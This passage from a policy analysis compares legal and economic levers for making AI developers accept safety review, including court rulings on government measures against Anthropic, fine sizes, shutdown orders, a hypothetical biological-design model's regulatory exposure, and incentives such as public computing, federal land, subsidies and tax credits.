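Judge Lin in San Francisco instead used the same kind of evidence to decide whether the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. She found that they threatened to cripple the company, and the government didn't dispute that they would have a chilling effect. She was also reviewing broader measures than the D.C. Circuit was.

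Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so the worst outcome did not occur. Rao may still have been right, because Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month. But the company warns investors in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that customers may delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts.

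Both sets of statements should be discounted somewhat, because Rao was asking a court for urgent help and companies list risks generously in a prospectus so that investors can't later sue them for leaving something out. The estimate of hundreds of millions is more relevant to the exclusion that remains in force, which covers only the department's supply chain. A loss of $500 million would be about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is roughly ten times the share from the contract alone, but the company could still absorb it.

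### Fines, shutdowns and moving abroad

A statute doesn't need to offer Anthropic anything, but its penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. The maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes. If breaking a rule saved the company $100 million, a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

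The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is very different. If Anthropic's revenue in every quarter matched the third quarter's, it would total $68 billion a year, and the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A 5% chance of paying that fine would outweigh a gain of $100 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act falls between the two, because its daily penalties could reach $100 million after 100 days.

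An order to stop selling a model can cost more than most fines. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, when the export letter led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that revenue depended on the two models. If a tenth did, and customers did not switch to other Claude models, eighteen days without them would have cost about $230 million, more than the military agreement's ceiling.

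Officials can easily see whether a company has obeyed an order to withdraw a public model, so they are almost certain to detect a violation. Without inspectors or whistleblowers, they are unlikely to detect violations of a ban on internal use, and even a very large penalty may not deter anyone.

Moving abroad is the remaining way to avoid a statute. A frontier developer would have to relocate researchers and give up or replace data centres it has already agreed to pay for. Moving would also do little to avoid a law like the EU's, which applies to anyone selling in the EU market. A small company with twenty employees and rented computing could move far more cheaply, so a licensing statute is easier for small developers to avoid than for large ones.

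### One biological-design model under every instrument

Suppose a California company uses investors' money to train a model that designs virus shells for gene therapy. Doctors want shells that can deliver a gene to particular human cells, but someone could use the same ability to help a dangerous virus infect new hosts. The company trains the model with 10²⁴ computing operations and sells access to drug companies. Its annual revenue is $60 million, including $6 million from one federal health agency that buys through a cloud reseller. A university partner makes and tests some of the designs in its own laboratory under a $2 million NIH grant.

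The table shows what each instrument could do about this project. The last row describes a hypothetical American law modelled on Britain's licensing system for embryo research.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Trigger | Inspection | Power to stop work | Sanction | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant condition | The university | Federal life-science funding | University committee; federal panel for potential DGOF research | NIH can halt the funded tests | Lost grants, fraud penalties, debarment | The company tests designs in its own laboratory |
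| Procurement term | The company, through the reseller | The federal sale | Whatever tests the contract allows | The agency can end its own use | Lost sales, fraud penalties, debarment | Stop selling to the government |
| Select agent statute | Anyone holding a listed agent | Possession | Visits without notice | CDC can suspend registration | Fines, prison | Work only with unlisted viruses |
| Export letter | The company | Notice from Commerce | None required | Commerce can cut off foreign users | Civil and criminal penalties | Serve only Americans and permanent residents |
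| SB 53 | Nobody in this project | Training above 10²⁶ operations | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Stay below the threshold |
| Licensing statute (invented) | The company and the university | Starting the listed work | Before and during the work | The regulator can refuse or suspend a licence | Fines, prison | Stop, redesign the project or move abroad |

The grant condition applies to the project's work in the university's laboratory. If a planned test might produce a listed outcome, the university has to assess the test and send it to the federal panel. The reviewers would examine the designs the university wants to build, but not the model's other possible designs. If the company paid for the tests itself, the university would only have to identify them and report them once a year. If the company did them in its own laboratory, nobody would have to report them. The company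 could also buy its DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders, which the university won't be allowed to do once the new purchasing rule takes full effect.

A federal agency has several ordinary remedies, which Anthropic's brief lists for contracts in general. It can stop work, terminate for convenience or for cause, order changes within the scope of the contract, negotiate the removal of a subcontractor, or find a company unfit for future awards. These remedies affect the contractor's federal business but would not stop a drug company from using the same model.

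Suppose the agency did ask for more and required an outside safety review of every model the company trains, at a cost of $3 million a year. The federal sale earns the company only $900,000 at a 15% margin, so it would give up a tenth of its revenue to avoid the review. Now suppose that refusing would also cost it $18 million in sales to federal contractors. The profit at stake would rise to $3.6 million, and the company would accept the review. A condition on a small purchase can therefore be effective if refusing it also threatens the company's sales to other customers.

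The select agent statute doesn't apply to a design on a computer, and it would apply to the laboratory work only if someone held a listed agent. The project used one-hundredth of the computing power needed for SB 53 to apply. Biden's reporting rule had a lower threshold for biological models and would have covered the project, but that rule is no longer in force.

None of the existing instruments would require anyone to check the model before the company sold it to an American buyer. The hypothetical licensing statute would require a check if its definition covered software that designs viruses. Legislators would have trouble writing that definition because tools for making safer gene therapies overlap with tools for altering dangerous viruses. A threshold based on computing power is easier to apply, but specialised biological models can stay well below the level set for general-purpose models.

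### Public computing power

If developers have little reason to accept existing grants, the government could offer them something more useful, such as time on its supercomputers. The Energy Department already lets outside researchers use its machines, generally for free if they agree to publish their results. Users who want to keep their results private pay the full cost.

This offer would mean little to Anthropic. Frontier, the department's supercomputer at Oak Ridge, has about 38,000 graphics processors. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for access to up to a million of Google's AI chips. The chips differ, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but the government couldn't meet a leading developer's needs without displacing most of its own scientists.

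For the biological-design company, by contrast, public computing could be worth slightly more than the safety review would cost. At 30% of its theoretical speed, Frontier could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three days, using about 2.4 million processor-hours. At an assumed commercial price of $1.50 an hour, that would be worth $3.6 million, compared with $3 million for the review. Small developers could therefore be willing to accept a review in exchange for public computing, including some whose models fall below the thresholds in the frontier AI laws.

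A company that makes its money from a model won't want to publish it, and publishing a model that designs viruses could be the most dangerous thing to do with it. The government would therefore first have to replace the duty to publish in the existing terms with a duty to undergo review, at least for this kind of work.

### Federal land

Land may be worth more to a large developer, mainly because a site with power and permits can save time. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites for AI data centres. Companies that used the sites would have had to meet security standards and assess the national security implications of the powerful models they developed. These terms came close to making research review a condition of the lease. President Trump revoked the order that July, but his administration has continued to offer federal sites,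 including land at Oak Ridge, to data-centre developers.

Opening a site sooner could save a developer money on short-term computing. Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. If a federal site opened six months earlier than a private one and saved a developer $100 million a month in short-term computing, V would be $600 million, enough to justify a fairly expensive review.

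A lease also has some practical advantages. It can last for decades, and a company that has built a data centre can't easily leave. But the builder often rents computing to several developers, so the lease would have to require the builder to pass the review duty on to them. A developer could also train its riskiest model at a private site, unless the lease covered all its models. Federal agencies would need authority from Congress to include a term that broad, and developers with enough private sites would decline it.

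### Subsidies and tax breaks

The semiconductor industry shows that rich companies will accept restrictions in exchange for enough money. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Commerce Department can reclaim the entire award from a company that materially expands certain chipmaking in China or another country of concern within ten years. The restriction applies to what a recipient does outside the factory that the government is helping to pay for. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC accepted these terms for up to $6.6 billion in grants, about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to invest in Arizona.

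Matching that offer for AI would be very expensive. A tenth of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments is about $90 billion. Even 1% would be about $9 billion, more than twice the estimated total federal spending on AI research in fiscal 2025. Taxpayers would also pay for data centres that investors were already willing to finance.

Attaching a condition to the federal research tax credit would cost less because developers can already claim the credit. Under one method, a company gets 14% of its qualifying research spending above half its average for the previous three years. Spending on rented computers used for research can count. A developer with $10 billion in qualifying spending this year and an average of $4 billion over the previous three years would calculate a credit of 14% of $8 billion, or $1.12 billion, before any reductions. Congress has already limited what the credit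 covers by excluding research done outside the United States.

If Congress made the tax credit depend on passing an outside safety review, a large developer that didn't pass could lose over a billion dollars a year. A company that owes no tax would lose less, although it can generally save the credit for later years. Tax officials are poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, so they would have to rely on certificates from another agency or a licensed assessor. The condition would require a new law, and a developer could still keep its project secret by giving up the credit.
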